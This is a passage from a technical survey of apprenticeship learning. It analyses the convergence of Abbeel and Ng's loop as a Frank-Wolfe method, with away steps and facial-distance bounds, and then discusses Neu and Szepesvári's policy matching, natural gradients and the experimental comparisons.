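$$d' = d \cdot \frac{b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}} \;\le\; d \cdot \frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2+d^2}}.$$

The max-margin version searches a region that contains the line segment from $\bar\mu$ to $\mu'$, so it gets at least as close in the same round.

While $d$ is still above $\varepsilon$, each round multiplies it by at most $D/\sqrt{D^2+\varepsilon^2}$. The first distance is at most $D$, so the loop reaches $\varepsilon$ within roughly $(2D^2/\varepsilon^2)\log(D/\varepsilon)$ rounds, which is the theorem. (The lemma as printed has $k$ where the theorem's proof uses $\sqrt{k}$, and $\sqrt{k}$ is right.)

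This argument is wasteful, because it treats every round as if it were the last and slowest one. Squaring the inequality and turning it upside down gives

$$\frac{1}{d'^2} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{d^2} + \frac{1}{D^2}.$$

So $1/d^2$ grows by at least $1/D^2$ per round, and after $n$ rounds the distance is at most $D/\sqrt{n+1}$. It follows that $k/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds are enough, with no logarithm. With 10 features, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, that is 1,000 rounds instead of about 6,900. (Syed and Schapire's game needs only $\log k$ where this bound has $k$.)

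Even the better bound is very loose. In Abbeel and Ng's gridworld, with 64 features and distances rescaled by $1-\gamma$, it limits the distance after 30 rounds to at most $8/\sqrt{31} \approx 1.44$. This is uninformative because each cell belongs to exactly one region, so no two policies on that grid can be more than $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ apart. Using $\sqrt2$ for $D$ lowers the bound to 0.25, but the distances that Abbeel and Ng plotted are all below 0.04.

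### The projection version is a Frank-Wolfe method

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues noticed that the projection version is the Frank-Wolfe method applied to apprenticeship learning. Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published this method in 1956 for minimising a smooth convex function $h$ over a convex set. At each step, it replaces $h$ by its linear approximation at the current point, finds the point of the set that minimises this approximation, and moves part of the way there. The method is useful when linear functions are easy to minimise over the set but the set is otherwise hard to handle.

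The set here is the polytope of achievable feature expectations, whose corners are deterministic policies, and the function is

$$h(\mu) = \tfrac12\|\mu - \mu_E\|_2^2.$$

The gradient of $h$ at $\bar\mu$ is $\bar\mu - \mu_E$, the negative of the reward vector $w$. Minimising the linear approximation therefore means finding the best policy for the reward $w \cdot \phi$, which is the forward step. The projection version chooses the step size $\alpha_i$ that minimises $h$ along the line. Despite its name, the "projection algorithm" thus belongs to a family of methods whose advantage is that they never project onto the set, as Zahavy and colleagues remark.

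The standard Frank-Wolfe theorem bounds $h$ by $2D^2/(t+1)$ after $t$ rounds when $\mu_E$ lies in the polytope. This again removes the logarithm, but the constant is four times larger than in the direct calculation. Because of this connection, sixty years of results on Frank-Wolfe methods apply to the loop, including results on why it slows down.

The loop slows down because it zigzags. When the target is on or near the boundary of the polytope, the planner keeps returning the corners of the nearby face in turn, as it did with loops A and B in the three-loop example. Each step runs almost parallel to the face and gets only slightly closer to it. *On the Global Linear Convergence of Frank-Wolfe Optimization Variants* (Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi, 2015) cites lower bounds from around 1970 showing that, for a large class of problems with the solution on a face, $h$ can't fall much faster than $1/t$.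 The slow rate is therefore a property of the algorithm, and a better proof wouldn't remove it.

An expert in the interior of the polytope is easier to match. If a ball of radius $r$ around $\mu_E$ fits inside the polytope, some policy beats the expert by $r\|w\|_2$ under the current reward, so the planner's corner is at least $d + r$ ahead instead of $d$. Each round then multiplies the distance by at most $D/\sqrt{D^2+r^2}$, however small the distance already is. In optimisation this is called a *linear* rate: the error falls geometrically, and each extra digit of accuracy takes the same number of rounds. But an expert who is optimal for some nonzero reward is usually on the boundary, where $r = 0$ and the factor is 1, so the loop has more trouble matching a perfect expert than a mediocre one.

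### Away steps

Wolfe's own remedy, from 1970, was to let the method move away from a bad corner as well as towards a good one. His version didn't always converge. Guélat and Marcotte fixed this in 1986, but the rate they proved depended on the solution's distance from the boundary of its face, which can be arbitrarily small. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi proved a rate that depends only on the shape of the polytope, and Zahavy and colleagues extended it to apprenticeship learning.

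The modified loop keeps a list of the policies in the current mix with their probabilities $\lambda_j$. Each round goes as follows:

1. Set $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$ and compute the optimal policy for it, with feature expectations $\mu'$, as before.
2. Find the policy $j$ in the current mix that scores lowest under $w$.
3. Compare the gain from moving towards the new policy, $w \cdot (\mu' - \bar\mu)$, with the gain from moving away from the bad one, $w \cdot (\bar\mu - \mu^{(j)})$, and take the direction with the larger gain.
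4. Move to the point in that direction closest to $\mu_E$. An away step can be at most $\lambda_j/(1-\lambda_j)$ times the distance from $\mu^{(j)}$ to $\bar\mu$, because beyond that policy $j$ would have a negative probability.

An away step of size $\alpha$ multiplies every probability by $1+\alpha$ and then subtracts $\alpha$ from policy $j$'s probability. If the step is as large as allowed, policy $j$'s probability falls to zero and the policy leaves the mix, which is called a drop step. Away steps need no extra planning, only a few more dot products.

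On the three loops, the first two steps are the same as before and leave the learner 0.154 from the expert, with 31% of its weight on loop C. The away step from C then has the larger gain. It cuts C's share to 10.7%, close to the expert's 10%, and reduces the distance to 0.015, compared with 0.124 after the ordinary third step.

The proof of the linear rate is short once one geometric fact is in place. The larger of the two gains is at least half their sum, and the sum is $w \cdot (\mu' - \mu^{(j)})$, the gap under the current reward between the best policy available and the worst one in use. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi show that this gap is at least $C d$, where $C > 0$ is a constant of the polytope. So the chosen direction has a gain of at least $Cd/2$. A step in a direction of length at most $D$ with that gain reduces $d^2$ by at least

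$$\frac{(Cd/2)^2}{D^2} = \frac{C^2}{4D^2}\,d^2.$$

A drop step may achieve less, because its limit cuts it short. But each drop step removes a policy that an earlier step added, so at most half of the rounds are drop steps. After $t$ rounds, then,

$$h(\bar\mu_t) \le h(\bar\mu_0)\,e^{-\rho t}, \qquad \rho = \frac{C^2}{8D^2} = \frac{(1-\gamma)^2C^2}{8k}.$$

Zahavy and colleagues present this as the first linear rate for apprenticeship learning, but Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi's theorem also covers the "fully corrective" Frank-Wolfe method, which re-optimises the weights of all the corners found so far after every step. The max-margin version, which Abbeel and Ng published in 2004, is such a method. It has no drop steps, so its guaranteed rate is twice as good. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) gives the same rate for the fully corrective method on the polytope of occupancy measures. The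 max-margin version may have done no better than the projection version in the gridworld because thirty rounds were too few. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi mention another lower bound, of order $1/t$, for every method that adds one corner per round. It applies as long as the number of rounds is no larger than the dimension, and the gridworld had 64 features.

Zahavy and colleagues compared the projection version with and without away steps on two small tasks, averaging 10 runs of each. One was a 5-by-5 grid with a single rewarding cell, run for 100 rounds. The other was a three-lane driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road, run for 50 rounds. The version with away steps did clearly better on both. The forward step was Q-learning, which learns by trial and error, with only 300 training steps on the grid and 1,000 on the road. The learner also estimated its own feature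 expectations from simulated runs. Neither task therefore met the theorem's assumptions, but the gap between the methods widened as the team used more computation and came closer to meeting them. That is encouraging, but they didn't compute $C$ for either task, so the experiments can't confirm the predicted rate.

### How slow a linear rate can be

Everything now depends on $C$. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi called it the pyramidal width and gave it a rather involved definition. Peña and Rodríguez found an equivalent and much simpler one in *Polytope conditioning and linear convergence of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm* (2015), the facial distance:

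$$C = \min_{F}\; \operatorname{dist}\big(F,\; \operatorname{conv}(\text{corners not in } F)\big),$$

where $F$ ranges over the faces of the polytope (corners, edges and so on, but not the whole polytope) and conv means the set of all mixes. In words, pick a face, take all the mixes of the remaining corners, and measure the gap. $C$ is the smallest such gap.

The feature expectations of the three loops form a triangle with corners $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. The facial distance $C$ is the triangle's smallest gap, which is 0.71, between loop C and the edge from A to B. With $D = \sqrt2$, this gives $\rho = 1/32$, which guarantees that the distance halves every 44 rounds. Adding a fourth loop with feature expectations $(0.51, 0.51)$ creates a new corner just outside the edge from A to B, since an even mix of A and B gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. The facial distance drops to 0.014 and $\rho$ falls by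 a factor of 2,500, so the distance is now guaranteed to halve only about every 111,000 rounds.

A real MDP may well have many corners like this, because many of its deterministic policies differ only in what they do in some rarely visited state. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022), a survey of the Frank-Wolfe family, notes that the natural extension of the pyramidal width to sets that aren't polytopes gives zero, so the guaranteed rate is probably slow for a polytope with so many corners that it looks almost round. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi ran the away-step method on increasingly flat triangles and found the constant fairly tight, so a loose proof can't be the whole explanation.

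Zahavy and colleagues left open the problem of bounding $C$ in terms of the MDP. In 2026 mathematicians made some progress on facial distances in general. Deza, Martínez-Rubio and colleagues (2026), in *Facial distance and diameter*, proved that in any polytope of dimension $n \ge 2$

$$\frac{C}{\text{diameter}} \le \sqrt{\frac{n+1}{2\lfloor (n+1)^2/4\rfloor}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{n+1}},$$

with equality only for a regular simplex, the generalisation of the equilateral triangle. A choice among endless loops that each have their own feature produces this best case. For apprenticeship learning the result is bad news, since it caps $\rho$ at about $1/(4(n+1))$. In 64 dimensions the theorem can't guarantee a halving of the distance more often than every 360 rounds, whatever the MDP. The algorithm itself may of course go faster.

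A lower bound on $C$ would be useful, but Peña and Wirth (2026) say in *Calculus of the Facial Distance* that very little work exists on even estimating it for general polytopes. They give some rules for doing so. One covers products of polytopes, which arise when a learner controls several independent systems with separate features. For $n$ identical systems, the rule makes $\rho$ smaller by a factor of $n^2$, so it is better to train controllers for ten identical machines in ten separate loops than in one joint loop. Another rule covers invertible linear maps, such as rescaling the features. It doesn't cover the map from occupancy measures to feature expectations, which usually reduces a great many dimensions to $k$ and so has no inverse. Peña and Wirth also give a three-dimensional example in which deleting a single corner reduces the facial distance almost to zero, so small changes to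 an MDP could have large effects on $C$.

With away steps, the linear guarantee is at most about $16(D^2/C^2)\log(D/\varepsilon)$ rounds, where $C$ is the facial distance, while the plain projection version needs at most $D^2/\varepsilon^2$. The linear bound is smaller only if $\varepsilon$ is below $C/(4\sqrt{\log(D/\varepsilon)})$, which is usually less than a quarter of the facial distance. With few demonstrations, the error in $\hat\mu_E$ may be larger than that, and then the extra precision is wasted. A better argument for away steps is that they add almost no computation and seem to help in practice.

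### When the estimate of the expert is out of reach

So far $\mu_E$ has been exact, but the estimate $\hat\mu_E$ can lie outside the polytope. For example, if the expert happened to meet unusually light traffic in every recorded drive, no policy will achieve the averages from those drives over the long run.

The one-step argument then fails, because the planner can no longer reach as far as $\hat\mu_E$. Abbeel and Ng deal with this in the longer version of their proof by drawing a small ball around $\hat\mu_E$ that touches the polytope and showing that the loop converges to the ball. The Frank-Wolfe reading is neater. The method minimises the distance to $\hat\mu_E$ over the polytope, so it converges to the nearest achievable point, which we can call $p$, and neither the $1/t$ rate nor the linear one requires the target to be inside. Projecting onto a convex set never increases the distance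 to a point of that set, so

$$\|p - \mu_E\|_2 \le \|\hat\mu_E - \mu_E\|_2.$$

Aiming at an impossible target therefore does no harm to the final policy.

However, if $\hat\mu_E$ is further than $\varepsilon$ from the polytope, the margin never drops to $\varepsilon$ and the loop runs forever. Frank-Wolfe methods avoid this by stopping when $w \cdot (\mu' - \bar\mu)$, the most that any policy could gain over the current mix under the current reward, is at most $\varepsilon^2/2$. Then $\bar\mu$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $p$. The learner has already computed both terms of the difference.

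A target outside the polytope can speed up convergence. *Revisiting Frank-Wolfe for Polytopes* (2020) proves that Frank-Wolfe with away steps converges linearly, at a rate that depends on the dimension of the face containing the solution rather than the dimension of the whole space. The result requires strict complementarity, which means that every corner off that face is strictly worse to first order. This condition can hold when $\hat\mu_E$ lies outside the polytope. It fails when $\mu_E$ is exact, unless the face is the whole polytope, because the gradient at the solution is then zero and no corner is worse to first order.

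### Errors in planning, simulation and features

Abbeel and Ng say that approximate planning causes no special difficulties, and the one-step argument bears them out. Scale the reward weights to length 1 and suppose that the planner's policy falls short of the optimum by at most $\delta$. Then $\mu'$ is at least $d - \delta$ ahead instead of $d$, and the growth of $1/d^2$ per round drops from $1/D^2$ to

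$$\frac{(1-\delta/d)^2}{D^2}.$$

With $\delta = \varepsilon/2$, the loop needs at most four times as many rounds. If $\delta$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, it may stall at a distance of about $\delta$. So the planner needs to be only somewhat more accurate than the final result.

Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, analyse the same situation and get Abbeel and Ng's bound with $\varepsilon^2 - \varepsilon_{RL}$ in place of $\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon_{RL}$ is the planner's shortfall under the unscaled weights. Their proof drops a factor of 2 on $\varepsilon_{RL}$ and bounds a logarithm in the wrong direction, so it doesn't establish the exact expression, but the qualitative result is the same.

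The learner may also have to estimate the feature expectations of its own policies by running them in a simulator. Zahavy and colleagues handle this with a stochastic Frank-Wolfe method, which keeps the same bound on the number of rounds if the number of simulated runs per round grows in proportion to the square of the round number. (Their printed formula has $D^2$ where the units require $D$.) For $\varepsilon = D/10$, the bound is 400 rounds, which take about 21 million simulated runs in total.

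Using the same number of runs in every round seems to require fewer runs overall. If each estimate is within $\xi$ of the truth, the errors affect the loop as a planner's shortfall of $\xi$ would, and the average of the estimates is also within $\xi$ of the true average. With $\xi = \varepsilon/2$ and 10 features, the inequality that Abbeel and Ng use for demonstrations implies that about 2,400 runs per round are enough for all 400 rounds with 95% confidence. The total is just under a million runs, and the final distance is $1.5\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$.

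These results assume a correct simulator. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* that most papers on apprenticeship learning treat estimating the transition probabilities as a separate supervised learning problem, solved beforehand. The loop then converges at the stated rate to a policy that matches the expert in the learned model. How well that policy does in the real environment depends on how accurate the model is, which more rounds won't improve.

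A reward that isn't quite linear in the features doesn't affect the number of rounds either, because the loop never sees the true reward. It only adds to the final loss. If the features miss up to $\beta$ of reward per step, the learner's shortfall against the expert under the true reward is at most

$$\varepsilon + \|\hat\mu_E - \mu_E\|_2 + \xi + \frac{2\beta}{1-\gamma}$$

once the margin test has passed. Only the first term shrinks with more rounds. The second needs more demonstrations, the third more simulation, and the last better features. Planning error is absent from the sum because it delays the stopping test but can't fool it.

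### A quantum version

Ambainis and Lim's main result is a version of the max-margin algorithm for a quantum computer. It doesn't reduce the number of rounds. The speed-up is within each round, where the running time depends on $k$ and on the number of actions through their square roots:

| Version | Time per round, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| Classical | $\dfrac{k + \lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert}{(1-\gamma)^7\,\varepsilon^6\,(\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon_{RL})}$ |
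| Quantum | $\dfrac{\sqrt{k} + \lvert S\rvert\sqrt{\lvert A\rvert}}{(1-\gamma)^{16}\,\varepsilon^{24}\,(\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon_{RL})^{0.5}}$ |

Ambainis and Lim acknowledge that the quantum bound is worse in its denominator. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and negligible planning error, the classical numerator is multiplied by $10^{15}$ and the quantum one by $10^{41}$. By these bounds, the quantum version would be faster only with roughly $10^{52}$ actions or features. It also requires an environment that the computer can query in quantum superposition, which is possible for a simulated highway but not for a real one.

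## Neu and Szepesvári's policy matching of 2007

In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2007) compare the learner's actions with the expert's, whereas Abbeel and Ng's loop compares their feature expectations. Their method, which they later called policy matching, searches for a reward whose near-optimal policy does what the expert did in the states the expert visited.

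Policy matching combines behavioural cloning with inverse reinforcement learning. As in cloning, the learner tries to reduce the disagreement between its actions and the expert's. But it does this by adjusting reward weights, which a planner turns into a policy, rather than by setting the action probabilities directly. Because the planner chooses an action in every state, the policy also covers states the expert didn't visit, where cloning has no data.

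### The objective

Let $\hat\nu(s)$ be the share of recorded time steps that the expert spent in state $s$, and $\hat\pi_E(a \mid s)$ the share of those visits on which the expert took action $a$. The learner chooses weights $w$ to minimise

$$J(w) = \sum_{s} \hat\nu(s) \sum_{a} \big(\pi_w(a \mid s) - \hat\pi_E(a \mid s)\big)^2.$$

States that the expert visited often count for more, and states the expert never visited don't count at all.

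Here $\pi_w$ is the policy that the planner derives from the reward $w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, with features that may depend on the action as well as the state. Let $Q^*_w(s,a)$ be the total discounted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. An exactly optimal policy takes the action with the highest $Q^*_w$. As the weights change, such a policy stays the same for a while and then jumps, so $J$ would be a staircase and gradient descent would have no slope to follow. Neu and Szepesvári therefore use a Boltzmann policy, which prefers better actions without always taking the best one:

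$$\pi_w(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_w(s,a)\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_w(s,b)\big)}.$$

A large $\beta$ makes the policy nearly optimal, and a small one makes it nearly random. (There is a slight inconsistency here. $Q^*_w$ assumes optimal behaviour from the next step on, while the Boltzmann policy keeps making occasional mistakes.)

### One round of the algorithm

1. Forward step: compute $Q^*_w$ for the current weights by value iteration, a standard planning method, and note the best action $g(s)$ in each state.
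2. Compute the derivative of $Q^*_w$ with respect to the weights. This is a vector $\psi(s,a)$ with one entry per feature, and it solves

$$\psi(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \psi\big(s', g(s')\big).$$

3. Apply the chain rule, first to the policy and then to the objective:

$$\nabla \pi_w(a \mid s) = \beta\, \pi_w(a \mid s)\Big(\psi(s,a) - \sum_b \pi_w(b \mid s)\, \psi(s,b)\Big),$$

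$$\nabla J(w) = 2 \sum_s \hat\nu(s) \sum_a \big(\pi_w(a \mid s) - \hat\pi_E(a \mid s)\big)\, \nabla \pi_w(a \mid s).$$

4. Inverse step: replace $w$ by $w - \alpha \nabla J(w)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size, and start again.

The equation for $\psi$ is ordinary policy evaluation with the features in place of the reward. Its solution is the feature expectations of a run that starts in state $s$ with action $a$ and then follows the best policy. Computing the derivative therefore takes $k$ evaluations of one fixed policy in addition to planning. Planning takes the most computation, so Neu and Szepesvári suggest running both steps at once, in small increments, to avoid a full solution in every round.

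On the two-lane road, suppose the expert always picks the right lane, $\beta = 1$, and the current weights are 0 for the left lane and 1 for the right. In the left lane, $Q^*_w$ is 9 for moving right and 8.1 for staying, so the learner moves right with probability $p = 0.711$. The learner picks the right lane with the same probability when it is already there, so $J = 2(1-p)^2 = 0.167$. The derivatives are $\psi = (1, 9)$ for moving right and $(1.9, 8.1)$ for staying. The chain rule gives $\nabla J = (0.214, -0.214)$. A step of size 1 changes the weights to $(-0.214, 1.214)$, which raises $p$ to 0.783 and lowers $J$ to 0.094.

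In this road example, the weights never converge. Only an infinite difference between the lanes would make $p$ equal to 1, so descent keeps increasing the difference. This does not harm the policy, because the best action was already correct before the first step. In their experiments, Neu and Szepesvári score the optimal policy for the final reward, not the Boltzmann policy.

### Differentiating through the planner

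The formula for $Q^*_w$ contains a maximum over actions, and a maximum has kinks. Neu and Szepesvári show that the kinks are rare. Suppose that a change of length 1 in the weights changes no reward by more than $R$. Value iteration starts from $Q_0 = 0$. If a change of length 1 in the weights changes $Q_n$ by at most $L$, it changes $Q_{n+1}$ by at most $R + \gamma L$. In the limit it changes $Q^*_w$ by at most

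$$R + \gamma R + \gamma^2 R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-\gamma}.$$

A function whose rate of change is bounded is called Lipschitz. By Rademacher's theorem, such a function is differentiable everywhere except on a set of zero volume.

When the reward is linear in the weights $w$, each deterministic policy's value is also linear in $w$, and $Q^*_w$ is the maximum of these finitely many linear functions. It is therefore convex and piecewise linear, with one piece for each region of weights in which the same policy is optimal. Inside a region, a small change in the weights doesn't change the optimal policy, so the equation for $\psi$ can treat $g$ as fixed. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use these regions in a second proof of differentiability. They also store the policy and derivative for every region the learner has visited and reuse them when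 it returns, which made their gradient method 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

At a kink, the equation for $\psi$ gives a subgradient, such as the slope of one of the pieces that meet there. Zero weights are an obvious starting point, but they lie on a kink because they make every policy optimal. Later methods avoid kinks by smoothing the planner. Li, Sui and Burdick (2017), in *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the maximum with a smooth approximation that they can make as close to it as they like. The gradient then exists everywhere, but the objective still isn't convex, so they restart from several random points.

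### Natural gradients

Many different weights give the same policy. On the two-lane road, for example, only the difference between the two weights matters. The plain gradient also depends on the units of the features. If a designer records a distance in kilometres instead of metres, the same policy has different weights, and gradient descent takes a different path.

The natural gradient, which Neu and Szepesvári take from Amari's work of 1998, measures a step by how much it changes the policy and not by how much it changes the weights. Let $H$ be the matrix of derivatives of all the action probabilities with respect to the weights. A small step $\Delta$ changes the policy by about $H\Delta$, whose squared length is $\Delta^\top G \Delta$ with $G = H^\top H$. The direction that lowers $J$ fastest for a given change of policy is

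$$\Delta w = -\alpha\, G^{\dagger}\, \nabla J(w).$$

$G^\dagger$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when $G$ doesn't have one. That happens whenever some change in the weights doesn't change the policy, such as adding the same amount to both lanes' weights.

On the two-lane road, a small natural step raises $p$ by $\alpha(1-p)$, a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to the expert. A plain step raises $p$ by about $6.5\,\alpha\,p^2(1-p)^3$, which is very small both when the learner is almost right and when it is badly wrong. At $p = 0.99$, a plain step with $\alpha = 1$ gains about 0.000006, while a natural step with $\alpha = 0.1$ gains 0.001.

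*Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022) examines whether the pseudoinverse makes the method depend on the choice of parameters again when many of them give the same model. For small steps, this dependence does not affect the policy. The step changes the policy by $-\alpha H G^\dagger H^\top$ times the gradient of the loss with respect to the action probabilities. The matrix $H G^\dagger H^\top$ is the projection onto the policy changes that the weights can produce, and rescaling the features leaves that set of changes the same.

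### What the method does not guarantee

Neu and Szepesvári prove that the gradient exists almost everywhere and derive the corresponding natural gradient. They do not prove that descent converges to the expert's policy, and they give no bound on the number of iterations. The objective is generally not convex, so descent may stop at a local minimum.

Neu and Szepesvári name an exception in *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2009), which compares five reward-learning methods. They write that if the expert is deterministic and visits every state, the problem is convex and can be replaced by a quadratic program with linear constraints. This can't be true of $J$ with a Boltzmann policy. The expert on the two-lane road meets both conditions, yet $J$ is 1.98, 1.76 and 0.50 when the right lane's weight minus the left lane's is −6, −3 and 0. If $J$ were convex, its value at −3 could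 be at most 1.24, the average of the other two. The claim probably refers to the underlying problem of making the expert's actions optimal, where the constraints are linear in the weights, as in Ng and Russell's condition.

A low value of $J$ also says less about performance than one might hope. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and $J$ uses the expert's true policy and discounted visits. A standard argument then bounds the difference in value by

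$$|V(\pi) - V(\pi_E)| \le \frac{\sqrt{|A|\, J}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With four actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, $J$ has to be below 0.000025 before this guarantees a difference of at most 1.

### The objection about feature scale

Neu and Szepesvári say that a flaw in the 2004 guarantee led them to their own method: it depends on the scale of the features. In their example there are two features, with true weights $w^* = (\sqrt2/2, \sqrt2/2)$. The expert has $\mu_E = (0, y)$ with $y > 0$, and the learner has $\mu(\pi) = (-\varepsilon, y)$, so the distance between them is $\varepsilon$. (The paper prints the learner's second entry as 0, but the algebra works only if it equals the expert's.) Now suppose that the true reward applies the same weights to rescaled features, with the first multiplied by $\lambda_1$ and the second by $\lambda_2$. The learner's value as a fraction of the expert's is

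$$1 - \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2} \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{y},$$

which falls without limit as $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$ grows. With $y = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the learner gets 90% of the expert's value in the original units. If the first feature should have counted 20 times as much, the expert is worth 7.07 and the learner −7.07.

The example is consistent with the theorem. Abbeel and Ng assume that the true weights satisfy $\|w^*\|_1 \le 1$ for the features the learner uses. The rescaled case violates this assumption, because the true weight on the learner's first feature is 14.1. Dividing the reward by 14.85 brings the weights back into range. The learner's loss is then 0.95, which is below $\varepsilon = 1$, as the theorem guarantees, but is about twice the expert's value of 0.48.

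The theorem holds, but its $\varepsilon$ is an absolute error in the units of the features, not a percentage of the expert's performance. A designer who doesn't know how the true reward weights the features can't tell whether a given $\varepsilon$ is small. Exact matching would remove the problem, because two policies with identical feature expectations perform equally well in any units. A smaller $\varepsilon$ also helps, but it requires more rounds and more demonstrations.

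In their 2009 paper, Neu and Szepesvári extend the warning to Syed and Schapire's algorithm and to maximum margin planning. They exempt policy matching and the maximum entropy method, which fits a probability distribution over whole trajectories, because both compare probabilities. They add that the problem is less serious when features take only the values 0 and 1. Abbeel and Ng's gridworld had such features.

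### The 2007 experiments

The main test was a 10-by-10 grid in which moves succeeded 70% of the time. The reward was a linear combination of five more or less random features, with weights drawn from −1 to 1. The learner usually saw 10 runs of 100 steps by an optimal expert. Neu and Szepesvári ran the plain gradient, the natural gradient and RPROP, which adapts the step size for each weight, for 100 rounds each. They compared these with the max-margin version of Abbeel and Ng's method, because they had found the projection version less reliable and less data-efficient.

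They repeated the test with features altered in two ways. In the *transformed* case, they multiplied the features by a random invertible matrix, so the true reward was still a linear combination of them. In the *perturbed* case, they added to each feature random noise of up to half its maximum, so the true reward was generally no longer a linear combination of the features. The table gives the mean squared error in the action probabilities, with the standard deviation in brackets.

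| Method | Original features | Transformed features | Perturbed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | 0.0473 (0.1476) | 0.0702 (0.0228) | 0.2473 (0.3007) |
| Plain gradient | 0.0011 (0.0068) | 0.0256 (0.0237) | 0.1377 (0.3428) |
| RPROP | 0.0130 (0.0134) | 0.0110 (0.0076) | 0.0197 (0.0179) |
| Natural gradient | 0.0051 (0.0010) | 0 (0) | 0.0163 (0.0165) |

The natural gradient and RPROP performed well with both transformed and perturbed features. The plain gradient was slower with transformed features but eventually found good solutions, while with perturbed features it did badly. Max-margin had the largest error in every column, but with the original features it caught up as the number of demonstrations grew.

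Some of the numbers look odd. An invertible transformation should not affect the natural gradient, so its improvement from 0.0051 to 0 must have another cause, perhaps a different set of runs. The plain gradient's entry for the original features is probably a misprint. Because errors can't be negative, a mean of 0.0011 with a standard deviation of 0.0068 would require more than 30 runs, whereas the paper's gridworld graphs average 10 or 25.

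A bigger reservation is that the score is the quantity that policy matching minimises. Max-margin is designed to match the expert's value, whether or not it takes the same actions, so it loses points wherever it picks a different action that is just as good. Neu and Szepesvári did give it one advantage by reporting the best policy it found in 100 rounds. Readers still can't tell from the table which method collects more reward.

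The other test was a sailing problem devised by Robert Vanderbei in 1996. A boat crosses a lake by moving between neighbouring waypoints in eight directions while the wind changes at random. Six features describe the boat's angle to the wind and the delay from changing tack. Five of the true weights lie between −1 and −4, and the sixth, for sailing straight into the wind, is −100,000. On a 4-by-4 lake, over five runs, the natural gradient's policy differed from the expert's in clearly fewer states than max-margin's did. Such uneven weights are close to a worst case for the 2004 guarantee. Scaling them so that their absolute values add up to 1 leaves the five ordinary ones at 0.00004 or less, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be tiny for the guarantee to be informative about them.

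### Later tests and the likelihood alternative

Choi and Kim tested policy matching on larger grids in 2011 and scored it by value. The plain gradient did better than the natural gradient, the reverse of the 2007 result. On a 24-by-24 grid with 144 features, the plain gradient's policy fell short of the expert's value by 0.67 and the natural gradient's by 8.97. The plain gradient did better on every grid and with every number of features they tried, from 36 to 1,024. Choi and Kim suspect that the natural gradient's measure of distance works poorly in high dimensions. That seems plausible, since $G^\dagger$ produces very large steps in directions that barely affect the policy, and there are more such directions with hundreds of features than with five. Their features were also all 0 or 1, so there was little bad scaling for the natural gradient to correct.

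Choi and Kim also added a Gaussian prior, which penalizes large weights and so stops them from growing forever. With 144 features, it cut the shortfall to 0.42. However, the prior was the same distribution that had generated the true weights, and a real user wouldn't know that distribution.

Other researchers kept the Boltzmann policy and changed the objective. Maximum likelihood chooses the weights that make the expert's recorded actions most probable, which means maximising

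$$\sum_{s} \hat\nu(s) \sum_{a} \hat\pi_E(a \mid s) \log \pi_w(a \mid s).$$

The logarithm matters most when the learner is confidently wrong. If the learner on the two-lane road moves right with probability 0.01, the slope of the squared error with respect to the right lane's weight is only about 0.035, so each descent step hardly changes the weight, whereas the slope of the log-likelihood is 0.89.

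In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011), a version of maximum likelihood with a smoothed planner collected more reward than six other methods, including policy matching, on a 16-by-16 grid once there were 30 or more demonstrations. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin compared maximum likelihood, policy matching and Syed and Schapire's algorithm more closely in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012). They argue that grids with random rewards are too easy because a learner only has to find the goal, so they designed two grids, one with a narrow passage past a pit and one with paths to follow. All three methods did well on both. In the narrow passage, maximum likelihood earned 0.987, against 0.996 for the expert. The other two each earned more than 0.95 but got stuck at poor solutions more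 often than maximum likelihood did.

The methods differed much more on the sailing problem. Ratia and colleagues gave each method 5,120 demonstrations and averaged 10 runs. They computed the derivatives, or feature expectations, in three ways: with the full recursion for $\psi$, with a matrix inverse, and with a single step of the recursion. Each cell gives the share of states in which the learner chose the expert's action, followed by the total reward, which was −11.76 for the expert.

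| Method | Full recursion | Matrix inverse | Single step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 93.87%, −11.76 | 93.91%, −11.76 | 94.53%, −11.76 |
| Policy matching | 90.90%, −1,630 | 91.05%, −2,035 | 93.91%, −416 |
| Syed and Schapire | 83.87%, −15,440 | 85.43%, −395 | 86.29%, −16,814 |

With a single step, policy matching agreed with the expert in as many states as maximum likelihood did with the full recursion, but its total was 35 times worse. Ratia and colleagues traced most of the loss to a few wrong moves against the wind. An objective that weights states only by how often the expert visits them cannot account for the greater importance of those moves.

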